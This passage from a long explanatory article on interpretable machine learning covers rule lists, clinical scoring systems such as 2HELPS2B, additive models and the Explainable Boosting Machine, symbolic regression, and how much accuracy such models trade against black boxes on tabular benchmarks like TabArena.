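| Inputs | Age, sex, prior offences | More than 130 |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between tests, so the two are equally accurate for practical purposes. Random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines did not differ significantly from them in accuracy. A rule list that used only age and priors was about as accurate.

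The result is strong evidence against the need for a secret model here, but it has limits. Both models are wrong about a third of the time. Angelino and colleagues also trained and tested CORELS on data from the same county, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use across the United States. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10, which the comparison reduces to "yes" for 5 or more and "no" for anything lower, so a court that sees the full score has more information than the comparison uses.

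The number of inputs matters because people have to enter them. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

Angelino and colleagues also let CORELS use features for race, but none of the best lists included them. Black defendants who were not charged again were still more likely than white ones to get a "yes", as they were with COMPAS. A possible reason is easy to see in the rule list, which relies on youth and prior offences. The black defendants in these records were younger on average than the white defendants and averaged 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6. People can therefore argue about the specific rules, although being able to see them doesn't make the list fair.

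The search had 122 candidate conditions to choose from. Checking every list of up to five rules, about 25 billion lists, would take about nine hours, and checking every list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years. With its bounds, CORELS needed about a minute or less. It usually found the best list within the first second or so and spent the rest of the time proving that no list was better. The difficulty of the search depends heavily on the penalty for each rule, because a lower penalty allows longer lists and excludes fewer of them. Lower penalties also made the rules change more from one training run to the next.

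### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a linear model whose weights are small whole numbers, so that people can add them up without a calculator. A risk score also has a table that converts the total to a probability. RiskSLIM, the program behind the five-line score for rearrest in the first section, chooses the features and their points together. It minimises a loss that penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, plus a charge for each line on the score sheet. The conversion follows the formula

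risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − b))

where b is the total at which the risk is 50%. In the rearrest score, b is 1. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7.

RiskSLIM also produced 2HELPS2B, a score that intensive care units use to predict seizures. Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, as *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* explains, so staff need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. Continuous recording is expensive, and doctors have to decide who needs it and for how long. The score has six lines:

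| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Occasional epilepsy-like discharges | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or independently on both | 1 |
| Extra sharp, fast or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief bursts of rhythmic discharges | 2 |

Here b is 3, so totals from 0 to 5 correspond to risks of about 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%, and a total of 6 or more to at least 95%. Suppose a patient has had a seizure before, and her EEG shows discharges on the left side that repeat once per second. She gets one point for the earlier seizure, one for the one-sided pattern and none for speed, so her total is 2 and her risk is 27%. If brief rhythmic bursts then appear, her total rises to 4 and her risk to 73%. If her doctor learns that the earlier event was a faint and not a seizure,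 both totals fall by one.

Struck and colleagues published the score in 2017 and tested it on 2,111 other patients in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk Prediction* (2020). Predicted and observed risks differed by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.7 in the original data. The team recommends one hour of recording for patients with a total of 0, 12 hours for a total of 1 and at least 24 hours for higher totals. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a three-site hospital system that added the score to its EEG reports to guide how long patients are monitored.

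That validation covers a specific use. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the 2HELPS2B score to 670 routine recordings from a Taiwanese hospital. Doctors had requested more than three quarters of them because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness. A table that converts points to risk, if fitted to one group of patients, can misstate the risk in a group selected this way, even if the findings and points still make sense. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* cautions against using the score for decisions about recovery or mortality.

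Even a well-calibrated score may not improve patients' outcomes. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial of 364 patients in which continuous EEG detected more abnormal activity than two 20-minute recordings, but mortality after six months was similar.

The whole-number points make scores easy to use but hard to find. With ten features and points from −10 to 10, there are 21¹⁰ possible scores, or about 17 trillion. Fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights is a shortcut, but it can ruin the model. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 round to 0, 1 and 1, which drops the first feature and gives the other two equal weight. Multiplying the weights by 2.5 before rounding gives exactly 1, 2 and 3, and the conversion formula can then divide the total by 2.5.

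*FasterRisk* (2022) also uses such multipliers and rounds more carefully. Within minutes, it produces a collection of good scores, and a doctor can pick one that makes medical sense. According to Rudin and colleagues, RiskSLIM can take up to an hour on thousands of cases and tens of features. Unlike FasterRisk, however, it can prove that its score is optimal.

Small whole numbers also limit which decisions a score can represent. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with a score for predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they searched. The score gives 3 points for a suspicious object and 1 each for a suspicious bulge and for sights or sounds of criminal activity. At a threshold of 1, police would search over 30% of the people in the data and find about half the weapons. At 2 or more, they would find less than a quarter. CORELS produced rule lists that fell between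 these two results, finding at least 40% of the weapons in well under 25% of the searches.

### Rules that are short in one form and long in another

A rule can be short as a scoring system but far too long to read as a decision tree. Suppose a patient is ill exactly when at least 6 of 11 symptoms are present. A one-line score can express this by adding a point for each symptom and predicting illness at 6 points or more. In a tree that tests one symptom at a time, the diagnosis isn't certain until six symptoms have been found present or six absent, so every path needs at least six tests and the tree needs at least 2⁶ = 64 leaves.

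The exact number of leaves is much higher, at 924, one for each possible course of a best-of-eleven match that ends when either side wins its sixth game. With λ at 0.01, GOSDT would never return this tree, because the penalty for its leaves would be 9.24, while always guessing the more common answer gives an objective of at most 0.51. It would return a small, inaccurate tree instead. If every combination of symptoms is equally common, a six-leaf tree that takes the majority of three symptoms is right only 69% of the time.

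Parity, meaning whether the number of "yes" features is even, is hard for both decision trees and scoring systems. With ten features, every path in a tree must test all ten, so the tree needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, the most any tree over ten yes/no features can need. A scoring system can't represent parity at all, because its predicted risk has to rise with the total score.

| Rule | As a score | As a tree |
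|---|---|---|
| At least 6 of 11 features are "yes" | One point each, threshold of 6 | 924 leaves |
| Exactly one of 2 features is "yes" | Impossible | 4 leaves |
| An even number of 10 features are "yes" | Impossible | 1,024 leaves |

Yet a child could follow the rule "count the yes answers and check whether the number is even". Trees and scoring systems don't include that operation, so a huge tree is weak evidence that a problem is complicated. Another kind of model is worth trying before a black box.

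### Where these models work and where they break

Trees and rule lists handle features that interact, and they cope well with outliers and missing values. One tree can also predict many different outcomes, such as a different treatment in each leaf. Scores suit problems in which separate pieces of evidence add up, and they make "what if" questions easy to answer. A score for sleep apnoea that Rudin and colleagues reproduce gives 4 points for being 60 or over, 4 for hypertension and −6 for being female, and recommends a test if the total is above 1. A 65-year-old woman with hypertension and a normal weight has 2 points. Without hypertension she would have −2, and the score would not recommend a test.

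These models perform poorly when many features each matter slightly, because the penalty per feature excludes them. Suppose that 40 features each improve accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and that their effects add up. With a penalty of 0.01 per feature, equivalent to 1 percentage point of accuracy, the model includes none of them and loses 12 points of accuracy. A lower penalty would bring them in, but a nurse could not add up a 40-line score at the bedside. The problem is most extreme with raw inputs such as pixels.

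Trees also can only approximate smooth relations in steps, because they predict the same value for everyone in a leaf. Suppose the risk of an illness rises steadily from 0 to 100% across the range of some measurement. With ten equal leaves, a tree's estimate is off by up to 5 percentage points and jumps by 10 at each cut-off. Keeping the error within one point takes 50 leaves. Scores with cut-offs have the same jumps. In the sleep apnoea score, a patient gains 4 points on her sixtieth birthday, although her health is the same as the day before. Replacing the cut-off with a smooth curve for age would remove the jump, and people could still read the effect of age from a graph.

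## Additive models and fitted formulas

A generalized additive model can give age a curve instead of a cut-off, and it can do the same for every other feature. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced this kind of model in the 1980s. Its form is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the predicted average outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a function of one feature and can have any shape. The link function g converts the prediction to a scale on which the contributions can add up to any value. For a price, g can leave the prediction unchanged. For a probability p, which must stay between 0 and 1, g is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.

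An additive model is a linear model if every f is a straight line. Rudin and colleagues point out that it is a scoring system if the functions have only a few steps, each worth a whole number of points.

### Reading a prediction from the graphs

Because each function depends on one feature, people can graph the feature's contribution against its value. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Its age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches 0.35 at 86. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value means a higher risk than average. The values are log odds, so being 86 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.35, or about 1.4.

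Suppose the average risk is 10%, which is −2.20 in log odds. Suppose also that a fever above 41.5°C adds 1 point, a normal temperature adds nothing, and each patient's other contributions cancel out. The predictions are then simple sums:

| Patient | Constant | Age | Fever | Total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 86, high fever | −2.20 | 0.35 | 1.00 | −0.85 | 30% |
| Aged 86, no fever | −2.20 | 0.35 | 0 | −1.85 | 14% |
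| Aged 40, high fever | −2.20 | −0.27 | 1.00 | −1.47 | 19% |
| Aged 40, no fever | −2.20 | −0.27 | 0 | −2.47 | 8% |

The fever adds one point for both patients, but raises the risk by 16 percentage points at 86 and by 11 at 40. The contributions add up only in log odds, so a feature's curve alone does not show by how many percentage points the feature changes the risk.

The age curve also differs from a plot of death rates by age. As *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains, training corrects each curve for the other features in the model. If older patients die more often partly because they have more diseases, some of the difference in death rates appears in the curve for the number of diseases instead of the age curve.

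### How the Explainable Boosting Machine builds its curves

The earliest additive models used splines, which are smooth curves made of joined pieces. On the pneumonia data, splines captured the main trends but missed details, and their accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression than to that of a newer kind of additive model built from small decision trees. The best-known program of the newer kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine, which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) describe in *InterpretML*. It works roughly as follows:

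1. It starts by predicting the average outcome for everyone.
2. It fits a small tree to the current model's errors, using only one feature, such as age. It adds a small fraction of the tree's correction, such as 1%, to the age function.
3. It recalculates the errors and does the same for the next feature. After the last feature it starts again with the first, and it goes round thousands of times.
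4. It adds up all the trees for each feature. Each tree is a set of steps, so the sum is too, and the program can store it as a table with one contribution for each range of values.
5. It repeats the process on random samples of the training data and averages the curves. The spread between samples gives error bars for the graphs.
6. It ranks pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining errors, and adds a function for each of the best pairs.

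Ordinary boosting also adds up many small trees, but each tree can test several features, so the sum doesn't separate into one curve per feature. It does if each tree is restricted to a single feature. A prediction then takes only a few table lookups and an addition.

Because the steps are small, the order of the features hardly matters. Suppose older patients also take more medicines. If the program added the first age tree in full, the model would attribute much of the medicines' effect to age before the program fitted a tree to the medicines. When each tree corrects only 1% of the error, fitting age first makes almost no difference.

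A function of two features can be read as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. The 46 features in the pneumonia data form 1,035 pairs, and cross-validation selected ten. One of these pairs is age and cancer, where the contribution falls with age among patients with cancer and rises with age among the others. Caruana and his co-authors suspect that this reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

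### Why one-feature terms are not enough

Suppose an outcome happens when exactly one of two yes/no features is "yes", as with the two medicines that cancel out. Leaving out the constant, a model with one-feature terms gives these totals:

| Case | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | f₁(no) + f₂(no) | No |
| Both | f₁(yes) + f₂(yes) | No |
| Only the first | f₁(yes) + f₂(no) | Yes |
| Only the second | f₁(no) + f₂(yes) | Yes |

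The first two totals add up to the same number as the last two, because each pair of rows uses all four values once, so the model cannot put the first two below a cut-off and the last two above it. For example, if "neither" and "both" each have a total of −2, the other two add up to −4, so at least one of them is −2 or lower. Changing the link function doesn't help, because the totals stay in the same order.

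One pairwise term solves the problem. It contributes 2 if exactly one feature is "yes" and −2 otherwise, and all other terms can be zero. The predicted probabilities are then 88% and 12%, and the term's heat map has only four squares. Unlike CART, the Explainable Boosting Machine tests the two features together, so it can find this term.

Pairwise terms still can't represent an outcome that depends on three features at once, such as parity over three features. Adding three-way terms would fix that case, but it quickly makes the model unreadable. With 46 features there are 15,180 possible three-way terms and 163,185 four-way terms. Each one is also harder to draw, since a three-way term takes ten heat maps if the third feature has ten values. The Explainable Boosting Machine supports such terms, but according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), it leaves them out of the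 graphs that explain the whole model.

Interactions also spread a feature's effect over many graphs. When each term uses only one feature, the age curve shows age's entire effect in the model. If the pneumonia model included every pair, a reader would have to combine that curve with 45 heat maps. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) concludes that keeping additive models readable lowers their performance on data dominated by high-order interactions.

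A model can have too many terms to read even when each term uses only one feature. Caruana and his colleagues also trained a model with over 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They listed the terms that contributed most for each patient rather than presenting the whole model. One patient had a predicted probability of 93%, compared with an average of 9%. The patient's top six terms, all for drugs given during the last stay, added 1.54 to the log odds, which multiplied the odds by about 4.7. But going from 9% to 93% requires an increase of almost 5 in the log odds, so those six terms account for less than a third of it.

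### The pneumonia study

The pneumonia data came from a project in the mid-1990s that aimed to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one of the project's data sets, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

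A less accurate program that learned readable rules found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was in the data only because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below the average. A model that relied on the pattern might have recommended sending these patients home.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected them for asthma, but it could not tell which other dangerous patterns they had learned. It therefore chose logistic regression, whose asthma weight was easy to change.

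Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covers 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352.

| Model | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, one-feature terms only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

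Perhaps 470 of the test patients died, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out the old neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, which would put them level with the best additive model. Most of that model's lead over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. When the researchers replaced the continuous features with ranges that doctors had chosen, such as 40 to 54 for age, the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01.

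The additive model also gave asthma a negative contribution, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Patients with the last two conditions may also have received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the summary of a talk for the AAAS, describes the same pattern for heart disease. The speaker's team believed that the 1990s network had learned these patterns too, and that nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had found only the one about asthma.

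The graphs also revealed defects in the data. The heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast rates but flat from 40 to 120, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated these rates as normal, and the data listed them as 0, the value given for 91% of patients.

### Readable but not causal

The asthma curve accurately shows what the model computes, and the model's predictions may be accurate for asthmatics who get the usual care. But the curve does not show the effect of asthma itself.

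Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die without intensive care, 5% would die with it, and all of them receive it. The records show a death rate of 5%, and a good model predicts 5%. If a hospital sends asthmatics home because of that prediction, 20% of them will die. No analysis of these records alone could reveal the 20%, because they include no asthmatics who went without intensive care.

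Doctors can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. They have to rely on medical knowledge and can't use the test data to check that they are right. The asthmatics in the test data also received intensive care, so the repair would probably make the model look slightly less accurate. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for additive models that control wind turbines. Engineers first train the most accurate model they can, and then an expert removes or adds terms, even if this reduces accuracy.

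Caruana and his colleagues apply the same caution to their own graphs. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of insurance, and the second might reflect doctors treating the very old differently. Either jump could also come from overfitting or from other features, measured or not. The graphs can raise such questions, but answering them takes further study.

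### When equally good models show different curves

The data determine only the sum of an additive model's functions, so different curves can produce the same predictions. The simplest example is adding 5 to every point on one curve and subtracting 5 from every point on another. Making each curve average zero removes this ambiguity. A similar rule for pairwise terms keeps effects that belong to a single feature out of the heat maps.

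These rules are not enough if features overlap. Suppose a table records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a high fever should add 1 point. The model could give 1 point to Celsius and none to Fahrenheit, half a point to each, or 3 points to Celsius and −2 to Fahrenheit. All three versions make the same predictions, but the last seems to show that a high Fahrenheit temperature protects patients.

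Statisticians call this problem concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of functions of the features, not all zero, for which

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

in every row of the data. Adding any multiple of this sum to a model changes its curves but not its predictions. In practice, a sum that is only close to zero causes similar trouble.

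Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) demonstrate this with artificial data in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. The outcome depends directly on features 1, 5 and 6, but feature 5 is nearly the square of feature 3. They used neural additive models, in which a small neural network represents each curve. A model with the three correct features had an average test error of 0.528. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error to 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. Both models have clear graphs, but the second attributes feature 5's effect to feature 3.

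The Explainable Boosting Machine tends to split an effect between overlapping features because it adjusts their terms in turn, in small steps. In the temperature example, each column would get about half a point, so a reader who looks at one graph would underestimate the importance of fever. The error bars wouldn't reveal the problem, since the split would be much the same in every sample. Splitting also makes the model harder to correct, because if asthma shares its effect with wheezing, deleting the asthma term removes only part of the pattern.

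Siems and his co-authors instead add a penalty to the training objective equal to the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features. They tested it on data in which the outcome was equal to the first feature and the second feature was irrelevant. When the second was an exact copy of the first, the penalised model relied on one of them, apparently at random. When the correlation between them was 0.9, it relied on the correct one more often. A moderate penalty removed the concurvity with little loss of accuracy.

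Zhang and colleagues object that a clean set of curves can still be an arbitrary choice among several. They add that contributions can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other non-linearly. When the goal is to learn about the data, they recommend letting experts choose among several models from the Rashomon set. An organisation that only needs predictable automated decisions may be satisfied with one model.

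### Searching for a formula

Some interactions among three or more features have a short formula, such as Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r². The effect of one mass depends on the other mass and on the distance, so an additive model of the force would need a three-way term. Taking logarithms turns the law into a sum, log F = log G + log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r, but the analyst has to think of doing that.

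Symbolic regression searches for the formula itself, including its constants. PySR, a widely used program described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023), generates formulas by a process loosely based on evolution. It represents each formula as a tree, with operations such as + and × at the branching points and features or constants at the ends. By default, it measures a formula's length by counting all of these points, called nodes. The formula 3.2 + x₁ has three nodes, and the law of gravitation has nine if r² is written as r × r.

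With the default settings, PySR starts with 40 populations, each with 1,000 random three-node formulas. It repeatedly picks 12 formulas from a population and usually selects the best one. It then copies that formula and makes a random change to the copy, such as altering a constant, replacing × with +, or inserting or deleting part of the tree. Occasionally it swaps parts between two good formulas instead. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, not the worst, which helps keep variants of one early good formula from filling the population.

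After many such changes, PySR simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a standard optimiser. Simplifying after every change would remove some intermediate formulas that can lead to useful ones. For example, x × x − x × x equals zero, but one more change can turn it into x × x − x × y. PySR also occasionally moves good formulas between populations.

The traditional way to weigh accuracy against length is to add a fixed penalty per node to the error, much as GOSDT penalizes leaves. PySR instead raises the penalty on whichever lengths have recently been common in the population, so that it keeps exploring both short and long formulas. It then reports the most accurate formula at each length. If the best formulas with 5, 9 and 15 nodes have errors of 40, 1.1 and 1.0, most people would choose the one with nine nodes, because the next six nodes improve the fit very little.

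Cranmer tested PySR on nine laws that scientists originally discovered from data, using the original measurements where they were easily available and noisy simulated data for the rest. PySR had five attempts at each law, of up to an hour each. It found seven of the laws every time, including Kepler's third law, Hubble's law and the law of gravitation, but never found Planck's law or the Rydberg formula. An attempt counted as a success if the right formula was among the formulas of different lengths that PySR returned, so a scientist who did not know the answer would still have had to pick it out. Cranmer, who wrote PySR, also judged the results by eye.

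Searching for a formula suits data produced by a compact law, because the number of possible formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operations. A search therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a short formula but little chance of finding a long one. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) reports that all known methods recover fewer formulas as the formulas get more complex.

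A correct formula also remains accurate outside the range of the training data. Kahlmeyer and his colleagues give the example of a cooling object, with training data from the first 35 minutes. A polynomial fitted those minutes well but predicted that the object would later cool below room temperature. PySR's formula did much better on the later data.

Similar formulas can be hard to tell apart, however. When x is 100, x² and x² + log x differ by about 0.05%, so a little noise hides the difference, although the extra term may matter to a scientist. PySR also returns its best formulas whether or not a compact law exists, so finding a short formula doesn't prove that one does. Hospital readmission, for example, depends on thousands of small influences and is unlikely to follow a compact law.

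Evidence from harder problems is less encouraging. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) cites a comparison of 12 methods on 28 data sets from cosmology and astroparticle physics, in which most methods performed poorly. In *Call for Action* (2025), Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues found that no single method was best on all data sets. According to *SysBio-SR* (2026), existing benchmarks consist mainly of artificial or physics-inspired equations, so they show little about how well symbolic regression works in fields such as biology.

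## How much accuracy interpretable models give up on tabular data

Interpretable models should do best on tabular data, so if they lose much accuracy there, the case for using them on images or text is weak. How much they lose depends on which interpretable model and which black box a study compares, and the best black boxes for tabular data have improved a great deal since 2025.

### Comparing interpretable models with each other

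Billa and colleagues believe their study, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, is the most extensive comparison of interpretable models so far. They tested nine methods on 137 regression data sets, where the outcome is a number such as a price, and seven methods on 79 classification data sets, where the outcome is yes or no. Four methods were tested on both types, making 12 in total. These include linear models, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar stored cases), GOSDT, PySR and the Explainable Boosting Machine. The team removed artificial data sets because many came from physics equations and would have favoured symbolic regression.

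Each method had up to 50 attempts at finding good settings within 6,000 seconds, then 300 seconds on one processor core to train the final model. The team restricted the settings to keep the models readable, for example by limiting ordinary decision trees to a depth of six tests.

In regression, the Explainable Boosting Machine ranked first. Symbolic regression, polynomial regression and an additive neural network called IGANN formed a second group, and linear models, single trees and nearest neighbours came last. When the team compared scores instead of ranks, the difference between the Explainable Boosting Machine and symbolic regression was not statistically significant. The top three mostly kept their places in a harder test, where the team left a quarter of the range of outcomes, such as the most expensive houses, out of the training data and had the models predict those outcomes.

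Symbolic regression did relatively well on small data sets and worse on large ones. Running it for longer did not help. Its formulas stayed short however much data it had, so PySR's bias toward short formulas probably ruled out longer ones that the extra data could have supported.

The methods had no stable ranking in classification. The Explainable Boosting Machine had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the results of the other five overlapped too much to rank them. Properties of the data sets, such as size and how much the classes overlap, explained 64% of the variation in difficulty in regression but only 28% in classification. Someone predicting a yes/no outcome therefore has little choice but to try several methods.

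GOSDT, which searches for an optimal tree, produced much smaller trees than an ordinary greedy program, but they were no more accurate and took about 100 times as long to train. The main benefit of the longer search here was that the trees were easier to read. Greedy search can fail badly, as it did on the Monk 2 data, but it doesn't seem to do so on most real tables.

Billa and colleagues call the extra training time an "interpretability tax". The name is slightly misleading, because they compared elaborate interpretable models only with simple ones, and none of the 16 entries is a black box. The study is a good guide to which interpretable model to try first, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy people give up by choosing one instead of a black box.

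### Older comparisons with black boxes

According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed in the 2000s that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining gap can still be noticeable if predictive power means the reduction in error compared with guessing. For example, if guessing is wrong 40% of the time and the best model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the improvement would be wrong 13% of the time.

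Later studies of additive models found smaller differences or none. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) tested nine kinds of additive model on ten data sets of 500 to 250,000 rows each. The best of them were about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) collected results for 430 data sets from 143 papers and found no significant average difference between additive models and neural networks.

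In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability for tabular data. This claim is modest, because a few data sets on which an additive model wins are enough to refute a strict trade-off, even if additive models lose on average.

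The results also depend on which black boxes the studies used. The boosted trees in the 2020 comparison were only three levels deep, and most of the neural networks in the 2025 review were multilayer perceptrons, a simple design that newer networks have outperformed on tabular data. An interpretable model that matches a weak or badly tuned black box may still be less accurate than the best one available.

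### The gap on TabArena

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena* to test each method at its best. They checked 1,053 data sets by hand and kept 51, 38 for classification and 13 for regression. They tried 200 random settings for most methods and also combined the best settings of each method into one predictor, called an ensemble. TabArena is a public leaderboard that accepts new entries, and by October 2026 it had 99.

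The leaderboard ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. It depends on how often one method beats another, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten expected wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings scores 1,000. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that Elo gives every data set equal influence, but this also means that a tiny win counts as much as a large one. TabArena therefore reports a second measure, called improvability:

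improvability = (the method's error − the best method's error) / the method's error

If a method has an error of 10 and the best one has 8, the first method's improvability is 20%. Lower is better. These are some of the October 2026 results, as reproduced in *TabAbax* (2026), a report by the developers of a competing model:

| Method | Readable? | Elo, all data sets | Improvability, classification | Improvability, regression |
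|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained network) | No | 1,859 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | No | 1,476 | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | No | 1,411 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Yes | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | Yes, if small | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Every entry in the table except TabPFN-3.5 uses tuning and ensembling. The Explainable Boosting Machine trails LightGBM by 156 points, so it should beat LightGBM on about 29% of data sets. It should beat TabPFN-3.5 on about 3%.

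The improvability figures show roughly how large these losses are. In yes/no problems, TabArena measures error as 1 minus the AUC. If an Explainable Boosting Machine had an AUC of 0.900 on a data set where every method's improvability equaled its classification average, LightGBM would have an AUC of 0.903 and TabPFN-3.5 one of 0.914. In regression, on the same assumption, if an Explainable Boosting Machine's typical error in predicting house prices were $10,000, LightGBM's would be about $9,350 and TabPFN-3.5's about $8,600. These conversions are rough because they treat averages over many data sets as if they described one.

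The additive model loses more in regression, although its clearest lead over other readable models in the study by Billa and colleagues was also in regression. This may be because several of TabArena's regression data sets come from physical measurements, such as the strength of concrete, the noise of an aircraft wing section and the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Such data often have little noise and strong interactions, and simple models do badly under these conditions, as described in the second section. However, the regression ratings are very uncertain because they are based on only 13 data sets.

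Tuning explains some of the disagreement with older studies. Without it, XGBoost and LightGBM, two popular programs for boosted trees, score 1,209 and 1,184, about the same as the Explainable Boosting Machine at 1,192. A researcher who tuned only the Explainable Boosting Machine would find it more accurate than the other two. The advantage of boosted trees appears mostly after tuning, although a third program, CatBoost, scores 1,361 without any.

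The Explainable Boosting Machine's rating of 1,254 is for a blend of several versions. For numerical outcomes, an average of additive models is itself additive, so people can still draw one curve for each feature. The blend rates only slightly higher than the best single setting, which scores 1,220. In the 2025 results, an untuned Explainable Boosting Machine trained more slowly than LightGBM but faster than CatBoost (4.7 seconds per 1,000 rows, against 2.0 and 6.8), and it predicted faster than both.

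### What pretrained models have changed

For several years, the main debate about tabular data was whether neural networks could beat tree-based models. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why Do Tree-Based Models Still Outperform Deep Learning on Typical Tabular Data?*, found that random forests and boosted trees outperformed neural networks on medium-sized data sets. They suggested this was partly because trees cope better with irrelevant columns and with outcomes that change abruptly. Many people took this as evidence that tabular data does not need deep learning.

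The result is dated. Only 12 of that benchmark's 47 data sets met the criteria that Erickson and colleagues later set for TabArena. By 2025, the best neural networks matched or beat boosted trees when both were sufficiently tuned and ensembled.

Comparing large tree ensembles with neural networks also teaches us little about interpretability, because both are black boxes. A model with 1,000 trees of 30 leaves each has 30,000 leaves, and every prediction is a sum over all 1,000 trees. Seet and colleagues note that the post-hoc method TreeSHAP can calculate exactly how much credit each feature gets for such a prediction, which would take too much computation for deep networks. But a list of credits does not show the rule that produced them.

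Pretrained tabular models have since overtaken both. TabPFN, the best-known line, is a neural network pretrained mainly on a huge number of artificial tables. A user gives it a table of labelled rows together with the new rows, and it predicts the missing outcomes in one pass, without changing its weights. On the October 2026 leaderboard, pretrained models fill at least the first 19 places. The best boosted trees are 25th, and the Explainable Boosting Machine is 58th.

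TabPFN's scores have risen quickly. Its second version scores 1,246 on the same leaderboard, about level with the Explainable Boosting Machine, but this understates its performance because TabArena substitutes a default random forest's results on tables too large for it. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version from May 2026 that scores 1,626, and TabPFN-3.5 scores over 200 points more. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a later leaderboard with 109 entries, where the leader scores close to 2,000. The Explainable Boosting Machine's overall improvability rose from 14.4% in 2025 to 20.6% in October 2026, probably because the best models' errors fell rather than because additive models got worse.

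These networks are also harder to read than boosted trees in one respect. Training boosted trees on hospital records produces a model of those patients, which people can at least inspect. A pretrained network's weights do not change when it receives the records, so none of the roughly 29 million weights in TabAbax, one of the smaller networks, describes those patients in particular.

Leaderboard results may overstate the advantage of complex models on noisy data. *TabAbax* discards artificial tables whose outcomes are too hard to predict, and warns that this may weaken its model on real data with a weak signal and a lot of noise. Many medical and criminal records are like this. The theory in the second section also predicts a smaller gap between simple and complex models on such data.

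### Average losses and losses on one data set

An average loss of 4% across 51 data sets could come from a loss of about 4% on each, or from no loss on 45 of them and an average loss of 34% on the other six. A hospital with one data set needs to know how much accuracy it would lose on that data set, which it can't learn from the average.

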